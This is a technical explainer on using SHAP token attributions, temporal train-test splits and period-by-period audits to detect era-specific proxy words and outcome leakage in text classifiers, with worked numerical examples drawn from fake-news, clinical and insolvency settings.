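# Using SHAP token attributions to find era-specific proxies in text classifiers trained on past outcomes

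## Why classifiers trained on past outcomes learn words tied to a period

A text classifier takes a document and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "fake" and "real" for a news article, or "goes home tomorrow" and "stays" for a hospital patient. It reads the document as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It learns how tokens relate to labels from old documents with recorded outcomes, as training adjusts its parameters until its probabilities fit those records. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), Chew, Lin and colleagues write the classifier as a function from token sequences to probability vectors over *C* classes. In practice, it is usually a language model pretrained on general text, with a small classification layer on top.

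Outcomes such as discharge dates in hospital systems and fact-checkers' published verdicts are convenient labels because they have already been recorded. But the records come from particular years and contain words tied to those years. A model can learn to associate a president's name with false stories and still treat the name as a sign of falsehood after the president has left office. SHAP, a family of methods that divide a prediction among the tokens of the text, is one way to find such words.

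### What training rewards

Training gives weight to any token that helps reduce error on the training sample. In a small sentiment dataset from Chew and colleagues, three positive sentences describe a film's "performances" as excellent, exquisite or stunning, and the only negative sentence describes a movie as horrible. "Performances" occurs in all three positive sentences and each word of praise in only one, so the neutral noun is the best predictor in this sample. A model that relies on it labels "lackluster performances" as positive.

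The same team then produced the effect on purpose. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every remaining review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative, then trained a language model on them. Before training, the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included negative words such as "flawed" and "disappointing".

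Spurious correlations also appear in ordinary data, without such filtering. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) kept only the stop words (such as "and", "of" and "the") in six datasets, shuffled them, and trained BERT, a widely used language model, on the result. A word like "of" is presumably not valid evidence about a restaurant, yet accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 77.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

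Collecting more of the same data does not help, as *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows with a simple model of biased collection. Suppose a word should carry no information about a yes/no label, but collectors discard a fraction *r* of the examples in which it appears with the "wrong" label. The probability of the favoured label given the word is then 1/(2 − *r*) instead of 1/2. With *r* = 0.5 it is 2/3, and a larger sample only estimates that 2/3 more precisely. The paper does not present this as a realistic account of how people build datasets, but the arithmetic also applies to data from a single period. Ten times as many posts from 2020 would only give a more precise estimate of how words and labels were associated in 2020.

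### Proxies and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association between two variables without a causal link between them, which arises by coincidence or because a third variable affects both. For a spurious correlation in text, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) requires, among other things, a factor that is informative about both the text's features and the label. The period can be such a factor, since it influences both what people write about and how often the outcome occurs.

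A proxy is a feature that predicts the outcome because it correlates with something else, not because it bears on the outcome. It is era-specific if the link holds in one period and weakens, vanishes or reverses in another. A shortcut is a proxy that a model has learned to rely on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. The distinction matters because data can contain many proxies that a given model hardly uses. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on full movie reviews, its predictions relied only slightly on the stop words, even though the stop words were predictive of the label.

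Three kinds of proxy recur in classifiers trained on past outcomes.

Some of the period-specific words that classifiers learn are fragments of stock phrases or templates. In *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) counted two-word phrases in social media posts about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had sorted into real and fake. "States reported" and "update published" occurred only in real posts, as did 98% of the occurrences of "total number". These phrases look like parts of an agency's routine case-count bulletins. They indicate who wrote the post, and they stop predicting its label when the agency rewords its bulletins.

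Names and event vocabulary are more clearly tied to a period. Murayama and colleagues found that 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" in headlines from 2007 to 2015 were in fake items. In the COVID-19 posts, 98% of the occurrences of "donald trump" were in fake items.

The remaining kind is outcome leakage, in which the input contains text that records or anticipates the outcome the model should predict. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) describe it in hospital notes in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*. Staff plan a discharge before it happens, so a note from the day of surgery can mention that the patient is going home tomorrow. A timestamp filter keeps that note because it predates the discharge. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes the general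 problem as features that detect an outcome the staff already know instead of predicting it.

Leakage needs no change of era. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports legal case descriptions that state outright which statute applies, when the task is to predict the statute. That would spoil the test in any year. (The remedy there was to mask every number in the text, dates and sums of money included.)

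A phrase can belong to more than one of these kinds. "Managed isolation", which occurred only in real posts, is pandemic vocabulary and probably also bulletin language. If a hospital's note template had a line for the planned destination after discharge, that line would be both a template fragment and a leak, and it would become era-specific once the hospital changed its forms.

### How the data change

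Temporal shift is a change over time in the texts, in the outcome rate or in the relation between the two. Write *x* for the text and *y* for the outcome. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, follow the usual terminology:

- The texts change, p(*x*). New names and new topics appear and old ones drop out. If the same text would still have the same outcome, this is covariate shift.
- The outcome rate changes, p(*y*). A disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* points out that this case, label shift, has a cheap repair: Bayes' rule adjusts the model's probabilities to the new rate, without retraining.
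- The relation changes, p(*y*|*x*), so that the same text now goes with a different outcome. This is concept drift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of models of hospital occupancy under COVID-19, when admissions moved sharply towards high-risk patients while people with milder illness stayed away.

These changes usually occur together, but a proxy can reverse even without concept drift. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with a toy world of restaurant reviews in which reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of the tendency, and a review of pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. That probability is 90% when α = 0.8, and falls to 10% if tastes flip and α becomes −0.8. Words like "delicious" and "disappointing" keep their meanings,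 and half of all reviews are positive in both cases. The relation between a complete review and its label also stays the same. Only the mix of texts changes, but a model that learned to rely on the word "pizza" is now wrong most of the time it does so.

### Why a random split hides the problem

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the documents, train on most of them and score the model on the rest. This catches a model that has memorised its training documents, but not one that relies on an era-specific proxy, because the shuffle spreads every period evenly over both parts. If "donald trump" goes with the fake label 98% of the time in the training posts, it does so about 98% of the time in the held-out posts too. A model that flags every mention of the name scores very well on them, and a model that weighs the actual claim can score only slightly higher. Geirhos and colleagues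 state the general result that test data from the same distribution cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

Murayama and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.960 on a random split of the COVID-19 posts. Models trained on three older datasets scored between 0.481 and 0.583 on the same test posts. The gap reflects differences in topic as well as time. The older datasets cover election news, celebrity gossip and general political claims, and a classifier trained on gossip might fail on pandemic posts of any date.

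Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, isolate the effect of time better. They took three datasets, each collected and labelled the same way over 6 to 19 years, kept the label proportions equal across years, and trained models on one year and tested them on another. Performance fell as the gap between the two years grew, though less for book reviews than for social media. Holzinger and Colletti also found that the drop varied by task. On Amazon reviews, they measured error in squared stars, with all ratings weighted equally. The error of recurrent networks (models that read a text token by token) rose by up to 0.128 on later years, to about 0.82. When sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most models lost only about three points of AUROC, a ranking measure explained below.

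The two papers seem to disagree about whether a same-period test is a good way to choose a model. Alkhalifa and colleagues report that the best classifier on same-year data usually stays the best later on, so a random split overstates the score but still picks the right model. Holzinger and Colletti warn that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust, but their own results on text support a weaker claim. On the Amazon reviews, the error of a simple network that ignores word order rose from about 0.76 to about 0.84, and on average it still did slightly worse than the recurrent networks. It did better than them only in the most distant years. So the ranking from a same-period test probably holds for a while, and how long depends on how much of the best model's lead came from words tied to the period.

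If a classifier scores about as well on later data as on a random split, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't learned words tied to a period, because a proxy does no visible damage until its period ends. In a comparison on advertising clicks, not text, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that random splits inflated AUROC by about 0.014 against one future window and by almost nothing against another. When a later test does reveal a drop, the score alone does not identify the tokens behind it, but attributions can help find them.

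### Spurious for which use?

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on company reports from 2020 and 2021 to predict insolvency, and the model gives weight to "lockdown". In those years the word is a fair cue, because government closures caused businesses such as restaurants to fail. Some years later it has become an era-specific proxy, because it mostly refers to past events but still raises the model's estimate of the risk.

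Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined the reasons given in 287 machine learning papers for calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers cited causality. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to unseen data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80), or not something a human would use (53), and a paper could give several reasons. Bell and Wang also note that authors rarely specify which unseen data they mean, and no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution. A non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. For example, the height of the tide does not make the night brighter, but it predicts the brightness quite well because both depend on the moon.

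Gardner and colleagues take the strict position that any single word that predicts the label in a language-understanding task is spurious, but they make a similar concession. They grant that "amazing" is a useful cue for sorting film reviews, though it is a distraction when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

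Once someone has decided where and when the model will be used, later data can show whether "lockdown" still predicts insolvency there, so the judgement is not arbitrary. Leakage is a different problem. A note about tomorrow's discharge may keep predicting discharge for as long as hospitals keep notes, but the prediction only repeats what the ward staff have just written down.

### How to read the scores

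Five measures recur in the cases. "Positive" means the outcome of interest, and π is the share of documents that have it.

| Measure | What it is | What an uninformative model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of documents with the correct predicted label | The share of the more common outcome, by always predicting it |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged documents that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the model flags) | 0 if it flags nothing |
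| AUROC | Chance that a random positive document gets a higher score than a random negative one | 0.5 |
| PR-AUC | Area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves | About π |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0; lower is better | π(1 − π), by always predicting π |

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) stresses that accuracy, precision and F1 change with the outcome rate even if the classifier stays the same, so comparisons between periods need care. A model that flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives has an accuracy of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.84 when half the documents are positive. When one in ten is positive, its accuracy rises to 0.89 and its F1 drops to 0.59. AUROC doesn't change under pure label shift, so it is safer for comparing years, but it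 doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. The Brier score reflects calibration, but it also has to be read alongside the outcome rate. For example, always predicting that rate scores 0.25 when half the documents are positive and under 0.05 when one in twenty is.

A classifier can also score well on one measure and badly on another. Cho and colleagues report three classifiers with an AUROC of about 0.9 and an F1 of 0 for next-day discharge. These classifiers rank the patients who go home above most of the others, but give no patient who goes home a probability above the alert cut-off, so a ward would never receive a correct alert.

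## How SHAP divides a prediction among tokens

SHAP measures a token's effect on a prediction by removing tokens in many combinations and averaging the changes in the output. The simpler method of deleting one word and running the classifier again can miss that word's effect, because the result depends on which other words remain. If a company report mentions both "lockdown" and "pandemic", deleting either one may change nothing, because the other is enough for the model to make the same prediction.

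The averaging rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee treated the features of an input as the players and the model's output as the payoff, and named the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They discuss three earlier methods that also used Shapley values to explain models. They showed that these and three other methods have the same additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values meet a short list of conditions.

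### The formula

Let *N* be the set of *n* tokens in a document. For any subset *S* of *N*, let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the tokens in *S* are present and the masker has replaced the rest. The attribution of token *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every subset *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of tokens in it. The second bracket is the change in the output when token *i* joins the tokens in *S*, and the first is the weight of that change. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so *n*! is the number of orders in which *n* tokens can be arranged. If the tokens join an empty text one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the tokens in *S* join before *i*. The attribution is therefore the average change that token *i* makes on joining, over all orders.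 (Each token keeps its own place in the text throughout. The order only determines when it appears.)

As an invented example, take a classifier that reads "pandemic delayed delivery" and returns a probability. It returns 0.30 with no token present, 0.60 with "pandemic" alone, 0.50 with "delayed" alone and 0.70 with both. "Delivery" never changes anything. For "pandemic", the formula has four terms:

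| Tokens already present | Weight | Change when "pandemic" joins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| "delivery" | 1/6 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| "delayed" | 1/6 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| "delayed" and "delivery" | 1/3 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |

The weighted average is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.15 for "delayed" and 0 for "delivery". The three values sum to 0.40, the difference between the output for the full text (0.70) and the base value, which is the output for the empty text (0.30).

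The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists the axioms from which Shapley derived the formula. The shares must add up to the total payoff, and players who never change anything get none of it. Relabelling the players must not change what each receives, and the shares in the sum of two games must equal the sums of the shares in each. Only this formula satisfies all of these. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set:

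- Local accuracy: the base value plus all attributions equals the model's output for the document.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input has an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a token's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other tokens are present, its attribution must not fall.

Consistency helps compare two versions of a classifier. If the retrained version responds less strongly to "lockdown" in every combination of tokens, the attribution of "lockdown" cannot go up. But the uniqueness result assumes the function *v* is already defined, so it does not determine what should replace an absent token in the model's input. For text, that choice is far from obvious.

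### Redundant tokens share the credit

Suppose a different document contains "pandemic" and "coronavirus". The classifier outputs 0.30 with neither word and 0.70 with one or both. Whichever word is added first raises the output by 0.40, and the second doesn't change it. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so SHAP assigns 0.20 to each, even though deleting either one alone would leave the output at 0.70.

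SHAP gives both words credit, whereas deleting one word at a time would score both at zero and miss the shortcut. But an attribution of 0.20 does not predict how the output will change if only that token is removed, so a remedy has to remove both words.

Sharing also makes repeated cues look weak. If a politician's name occurs eight times and any one occurrence is enough to raise the output by 0.40, each occurrence receives 0.05. A ranking of single tokens would put the name below an unrelated word with an attribution of 0.10, although the name accounts for four times as much of the prediction. Summing the name's values across the document corrects this. Crisis vocabulary is harder to handle because "lockdown", "quarantine" and "pandemic" can share credit in the same way but are ranked as separate words.

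### What replaces an absent token

A neural text classifier cannot take a text with gaps as input. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as a conditional expectation, the model's average output over inputs that agree with the document on the tokens in *S*. For text, computing this would mean filling the gaps with every plausible wording and averaging the model's outputs.

This definition can give credit to tokens that the model does not use. Suppose "managed" appears only in the phrase "managed isolation", and the classifier responds only to "isolation". Any text that contains "managed" must also contain "isolation", so the expected output is high once "managed" is known to be present, and the two words share the credit equally. That split is a reasonable description of how the words occur in the data, but not of how the model uses them. In practice, the usual methods ignore that the words occur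 together, because they treat features as independent or replace omitted tokens with a fixed substitute, so "managed" correctly receives zero credit.

Absent tokens in a text are usually replaced with a mask token or an unknown token, or simply deleted. The Python package SHAP uses the tokenizer's mask token by default, or an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. It can also replace a run of absent tokens with a single mask token. It produces one masked text for each combination of present and absent tokens and does not average over alternative replacements. For generative language models, an older version of SHAP replaces each run with a single ellipsis. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) replaces absent tokens with the unknown token, which normally stands for words outside the tokenizer's vocabulary.

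Each option has side effects. BERT was pretrained to fill in mask tokens, but a classifier built on it has normally never been trained on labeled texts that contain them. The unknown token may itself be a cue if rare names or misspellings were more common in one class. Deletion suits a model that only counts words, since an absent word has a count of zero. With a language model, deletion shifts all later tokens to earlier positions and can join words that did not belong together. Removing "not" from "not isolated" leaves a fluent text with the opposite meaning.

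The choice of masker can change the attributions considerably, even if it affects the model's output only for texts without any influential word. Suppose that, with a second masker, the model in the pandemic example returns 0.50 instead of 0.30 when "pandemic" and "delayed" are both absent, and its other outputs stay the same. "Pandemic" now receives 0.15 instead of 0.25, and "delayed" receives 0.05 instead of 0.15, although the document and the model are unchanged. Attributions from two periods can therefore be compared only if they were computed with the same masker.

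None of these maskers separates a word's effect from the effect of its position. *OrdShap* (2025) points out that existing attribution methods assume a fixed order of features, although sequence models' predictions also depend on that order. This could matter for documentation templates, where a phrase always appears on the same line, because a high attribution could reflect the phrase, its position in the note, or both.

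### Pieces, words and sentences

Tokenizers split many words into pieces. A tokenizer built before 2020, for example, will usually split "covid" because the word was not in its vocabulary. Since attributions are additive, a simple way to get one value for a whole word is to sum the values of its pieces. Another is to mask whole words from the start and compute one value for each.

Summing the attributions of a word's pieces can give a different result from treating the whole word as one unit. Suppose a word split into two pieces raises the output by 0.40 when both pieces are present, a one-piece synonym elsewhere in the text does the same, and having both words adds nothing more. With whole words as units, the two words are redundant and each receives 0.20. With pieces as units, the synonym is more often added before the pair is complete than after, so it receives 0.27. Each piece receives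 0.07, for a total of 0.13 for the split word. Summing can therefore understate names and new terms that are missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

Zafar and colleagues compared masking whole sentences with summing token values as ways to compute SHAP values for sentences. They computed SHAP values ten times for the same texts and the same model, then measured how far the top quarter of tokens or sentences agreed between runs. On their three datasets (film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles), masking whole sentences gave higher agreement than masking tokens, by a median of 12 to 67 points out of 100 for trained models. Summing token values into sentences often gave lower agreement than using the token values directly.

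Part of this advantage arises because a text of eleven sentences has only 2,048 combinations of present and absent sentences. The team allowed slightly more model calls than that, so little could vary between runs. Sentence-level values are also too coarse for an audit that has to find a name. An auditor could first use them to locate the influential passages in a long document, then compute token values within those passages.

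The same paper compared two BERT models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The top quarter of sentences was identical for both models in 53% of the film reviews, but the top quarter of tokens never was. On Wikipedia articles, the models agreed more on tokens than on sentences. Two classifiers with the same predictions can therefore have different token attributions, so an audit of one may not apply to a retrained version.

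### Logits, probabilities and long documents

SHAP can divide either the probability *p* or its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit. SHAP's example notebook *Using custom functions and tokenizers* uses the logit. The explanation toolkit ferret runs SHAP on the probability.

In the pandemic example, the choice between probabilities and logits hardly matters. On the logit scale, "pandemic" receives 1.05 and "delayed" 0.64, which is nearly the same ratio as 0.25 to 0.15. The choice matters a lot when the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1. A token that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.10 in probability and 0.41 in logits, while one that raises it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.01 in probability and 0.70 in logits. Probabilities are easier to relate to an alert cut-off. But when a classifier labels a document with near certainty, a strong shortcut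 may receive a very small attribution on the probability scale, because the other tokens alone would also have produced a probability near 1.

Documents can also be longer than the model's input limit, which is 512 tokens for BERT. The SHAP notebook cuts its texts at 128 tokens. If the classifier cuts the text, words beyond the limit don't affect the prediction and should receive attributions of zero. But some maskers shorten the text by deleting tokens or merging runs of blanks, which moves words from beyond the limit into the part the model reads. Those words then receive attributions for a prediction they did not affect. Cutting the text before running SHAP avoids this. If the classifier reads a long document in several windows and averages the results, SHAP can treat that average as the output.

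### Computing the values

A linear model on word counts has the output *b* + Σ *wⱼxⱼ*, where *xⱼ* is the count of word *j* and *wⱼ* is its weight. If the counts are independent, the SHAP attribution of word *j* is *wⱼ*(*xⱼ* − E[*xⱼ*]), where E[*xⱼ*] is the word's average count in a set of background documents. The base value is *b* + Σ *wⱼ*E[*xⱼ*]. Lundberg and Lee give it as *b* alone, but then the base value and the attributions would add up to the output only if Σ *wⱼ*E[*xⱼ*] were zero. For a logistic regression on word counts, this formula gives attributions of the logit.

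The background documents can matter as much as the weight. Suppose "lockdown" has a weight of 1.2 and an average count of 0.1 in the background documents. In a document that uses the word once, its attribution is 1.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.08. In a document without the word, its attribution is −0.12, so even an absent word has an attribution. If the background documents came from a year in which the average count was 0.5, the word's attribution in the first document would be only 0.60. An unchanged model can therefore appear to rely less on a crisis word because the background documents come from the crisis.

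Neural networks have no such shortcut formula, so SHAP has to run the model on masked texts to get the values. The exact formula needs the model's output for every subset of tokens. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, this takes on the order of 2ⁿ runs for n tokens, which is eight runs for three tokens and over a billion for thirty.

Sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over randomly drawn ones. For each order, the algorithm starts from the fully masked text, restores the tokens one by one and records the change in the model's output at each step. Each order takes about *n* model calls and gives one estimate per token. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many calls.

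Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all values together by linear regression. Each data point is one masked version of the document. The predictors are *n* ones and zeros for present and absent tokens, and the response is the model's output. A version with *s* tokens present gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of subsets of size *s*. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the regression to reproduce the base value and the actual prediction exactly. Versions with almost all or almost no tokens get the largest finite weights. With these weights, the coefficients of the regression over all subsets are the Shapley values.

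The pandemic example has six partial texts, each with a weight of 1/3. The values 0.25, 0.15 and 0 fit two of them exactly and miss the other four by 0.05. This division of the 0.40 has the smallest sum of squared errors. For longer texts, the regression uses a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee report that the regression needs fewer model calls than sampling Shapley values directly for similar accuracy. Zafar and colleagues used the SHAP package's setting of 2*n* + 2,048 calls, and the differences between their runs suggest that this is often too few for stable token rankings.

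### The Partition explainer

By default, the SHAP package uses a different method for text. According to *Partition explainer*, an older SHAP notebook, this method arranges the tokens in a tree. Neighbouring tokens form small groups, small groups form larger ones, and the whole document is at the top.

The algorithm first divides the credit between the two halves of the document, as if they were the only two players. Each half receives the average of its effect when the other half is absent and its effect when the other half is present. The algorithm then divides each half's credit between its own two parts in the same way, and continues down to single tokens. This rules out most combinations, such as masked texts that contain scattered single words from both halves of the document.

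The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. (A contributor objected on GitHub that groups nested at several levels yield Winter values instead, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* uses the name "Binary Winter values".) Owen values equal ordinary Shapley values for linear models but can differ for other models, sometimes for the better. In the example of the split word and its synonym, a tree that joins the two pieces first gives each piece 0.10, so the word receives the same 0.20 as its synonym. According to SHAP's documentation, any group of correlated features receives the credit it would have received as a single feature.

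The number of model calls needed to process a complete balanced tree grows with the square of the number of tokens. In an older copy of SHAP's source code, *_partition.py* stops at 500 calls by default, enough for roughly two dozen tokens. On longer texts, it splits the groups with the largest effects first. When the calls run out, it passes any credit still assigned to groups down to their tokens.

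This creates two problems for a search for shortcuts. An ordinary word next to an influential name may receive part of the name's credit because the algorithm never separated them. And a group that contains one token for the outcome and another against it may have almost no effect. The algorithm is then unlikely to split that group, so both tokens receive scores near zero. Raising the limit on calls solves both problems but requires more computation. The following table compares the computation required, and its sampling row assumes 100 orders.

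| Method | Model calls for *n* tokens | *n* = 20 | *n* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | None | 0 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Sampling | About 100*n* | About 2,000 | About 20,000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2*n* + 2,048 | 2,088 | 2,448 |
| Partition, complete tree | Up to about *n*(*n* − 1) | Under 400 | Under 40,000 |
| Partition, default limit | At most 500 | Under 400 | 500 |

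An audit of 10,000 documents with 200 tokens each would need five million model calls, even with the default limit of 500 calls per document.

### Interactions between tokens

A single number per token cannot distinguish two redundant words from two words that each add 0.20 independently, because both pairs receive 0.20 and 0.20. The pairs differ in their interaction, which is the output with both words, minus the outputs with each word alone, plus the output with neither. The interaction is 0 for the independent pair and −0.40 for the redundant pair. In the pandemic example, it is −0.10. "Pandemic" alone adds 0.30 and "delayed" alone adds 0.20, and the Shapley values split the −0.10 equally, giving 0.25 and 0.15.

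A document of 1,000 tokens has almost half a million pairs, and many more triples and larger groups. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the few that matter with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of tokens. A subset's coefficient is the average output over all masked texts, after flipping the sign of the output wherever an odd number of the subset's tokens are present. In the pandemic example, the coefficient is −0.125 for "pandemic", −0.075 for "delayed" and −0.025 for the pair. Multiplying the first two by −2 gives the Shapley values, 0.25 and 0.15. In general, a subset with an odd number of tokens contributes −2 times its coefficient to the Shapley values, shared equally among its tokens, and a subset with an even number contributes nothing.

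Computing every coefficient would again require all 2ⁿ masked texts. If most coefficients are close to zero, as *SPEX* assumes, an algorithm can recover the large ones from far fewer texts. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes *SPEX* as the first robust method for interactions to reach about 1,000 features. *ProxySPEX* fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and extracts the interactions from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many model calls as *SPEX*, and it reproduced language models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single value.

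The interactions would help decide which period-specific words to mask. A strong negative interaction between "lockdown" and "quarantine" would indicate that the classifier treats them as substitutes, so if only one were masked, the classifier could still use the other as a shortcut. Both methods still depend on the masker because they start from the same kind of masked texts.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients

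LIME also fits a linear model to outputs on masked versions of a document, but it gives more weight to versions close to the original and penalises complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee criticise these settings as heuristic, since the result generally doesn't recover Shapley values and need not add up to the prediction. An unweighted linear fit to the pandemic example gives the correct 0.25 and 0.15 but puts the output for the full text at 0.725 instead of 0.70. Integrated Gradients moves the numerical representation of each token in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value, and adds up how sensitive the output is to that token along the way. Like SHAP values, the results sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. The method needs access to the model's gradients, but the number of steps does not have to grow with the number of tokens, and Zafar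 and colleagues used 300. Its baseline raises the same difficulty as a masker, and the points along the path don't correspond to actual words. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, compared all three methods on fake-news classifiers and found only moderate differences within the same model, with Integrated Gradients doing particularly well on convolutional networks. They also warn that different methods can explain the same prediction differently, so a word that ranks high under only one of them needs a further check, such as removing it and measuring the change in the output.

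## Time-ordered tests and period-by-period attribution audits

An audit for era-specific proxies needs documents from at least two periods, because a single period can't show whether a word's link with the outcome is temporary. The auditor first tests the classifier on documents later than its training data. The auditor then compares, for each period, a word's SHAP attributions with how often the outcome occurred when the word was present. Finally, the auditor alters the suspicious words and checks whether the predictions change.

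### Splitting the data by time

The simplest temporal split has a single cut. Everything written before the cut goes into training and everything after it into the test. This gives one score for one boundary, and if the test year was unusual, the score will be too. Rolling windows repeat the test with several cuts. Suppose a bank has company reports from 2015 to 2022 and wants to predict whether each company fails within a year of its report. It could use these windows:

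| Training | Gap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
| 2016–2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| 2018–2020 | 2021 | 2022 |

A poor score in one row suggests an unusual year, while poor scores in all four suggest that the classifier's performance declines quickly after training. All windows have the same length, so a growing amount of training data does not confound the comparison.

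The gap is there because each outcome takes a year to observe. The bank doesn't know until December 2018 whether a company that reported in December 2017 survived the following year. If it trained on reports from 2018 and tested on reports from 2019, some training labels would record failures that happened during the test year.

Near-duplicates also have to stay on one side of the date that separates training and test data. Companies copy paragraphs from last year's report, clinicians copy yesterday's note, and a model that has memorised the first copy can classify the second correctly without having learned anything general. An auditor can find such copies by searching for long word sequences that two documents share. Moving the later copy into the training set would break the time order, so the auditor has to remove one of the copies. Removing the one in the test set gives a score for performance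 on new text. If copied text will be just as common when the classifier is in use, the auditor should also report the score with the copies included.

The dates used to order documents can be wrong. *Reading or Remembering* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that 28 files of minutes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, were stored under the date of an earlier conference call, which fell 3 to 66 days before the minutes became public. Splitting the data on those dates would have given a forecaster text that nobody outside the committee could have read yet.

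### How quickly performance falls

Alkhalifa and colleagues tested classifiers year by year and found that BERT's F1 score on tweets about gender equality fell by more than 10% when the test tweets were five years newer than the training tweets. That figure comes from a single pair of years, because the dataset runs only from 2014 to 2019. On book reviews, the classifiers did about as well on later years as on the training year, and sometimes better. The team attributes this to the reviews' shrinking vocabulary, which left few unfamiliar words in later reviews.

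They also looked for a warning sign that needs no labels. Their familiarity score divides the number of words that the training and test vocabularies share by the number that occur only in the test vocabulary. Its correlation with F1 was between 0.49 and 0.58 on the three datasets. An auditor could calculate the score as soon as new documents arrive, but it would miss most era-specific proxies, because a word like "pandemic" is still familiar after it stops predicting failure.

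The same general pattern appears in much larger models and collections. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate language model on each year of web text and compared its error on text from other years with that of a model pretrained on the test year. The difference grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the test year came after the training year.

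The same team ran 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including ones for classifying patents and software vulnerabilities. The older a test score was, the worse it predicted the model's score in a later period. One year's score alone predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers, but better at answering questions about newer news articles. The team did not train a classifier on one year's outcomes, so the experiments do not measure how fast such a classifier decays. They are still a good reason to report its scores year by year, since a pooled score would hide a recent drop.

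When accuracy does drop, the score doesn't show why. The bank's classifier could lose five points of accuracy because fewer companies failed, companies began writing about new topics, a regulator changed the reporting form, or "pandemic" stopped predicting failure. A change in data collection may also cause a drop. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest year-to-year change in their web text in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive it came from, widened its coverage and the number of distinct websites doubled or tripled.

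### Pretrained models that have read later text

A temporal split puts the test documents after the labelled training documents, but not necessarily after the text used to pretrain the model. If the bank splits its data at the end of 2020 but builds the classifier on a language model pretrained on text up to 2024, that text may include news stories about the companies that failed in 2021.

Contamination of this kind can also mislead an attribution audit. Suppose the model recognises the name of a company that collapsed in 2021. SHAP would give the name a high attribution, and the company did fail, so the name would look like a valid predictor. But it would not help the model identify companies that fail after pretraining ended.

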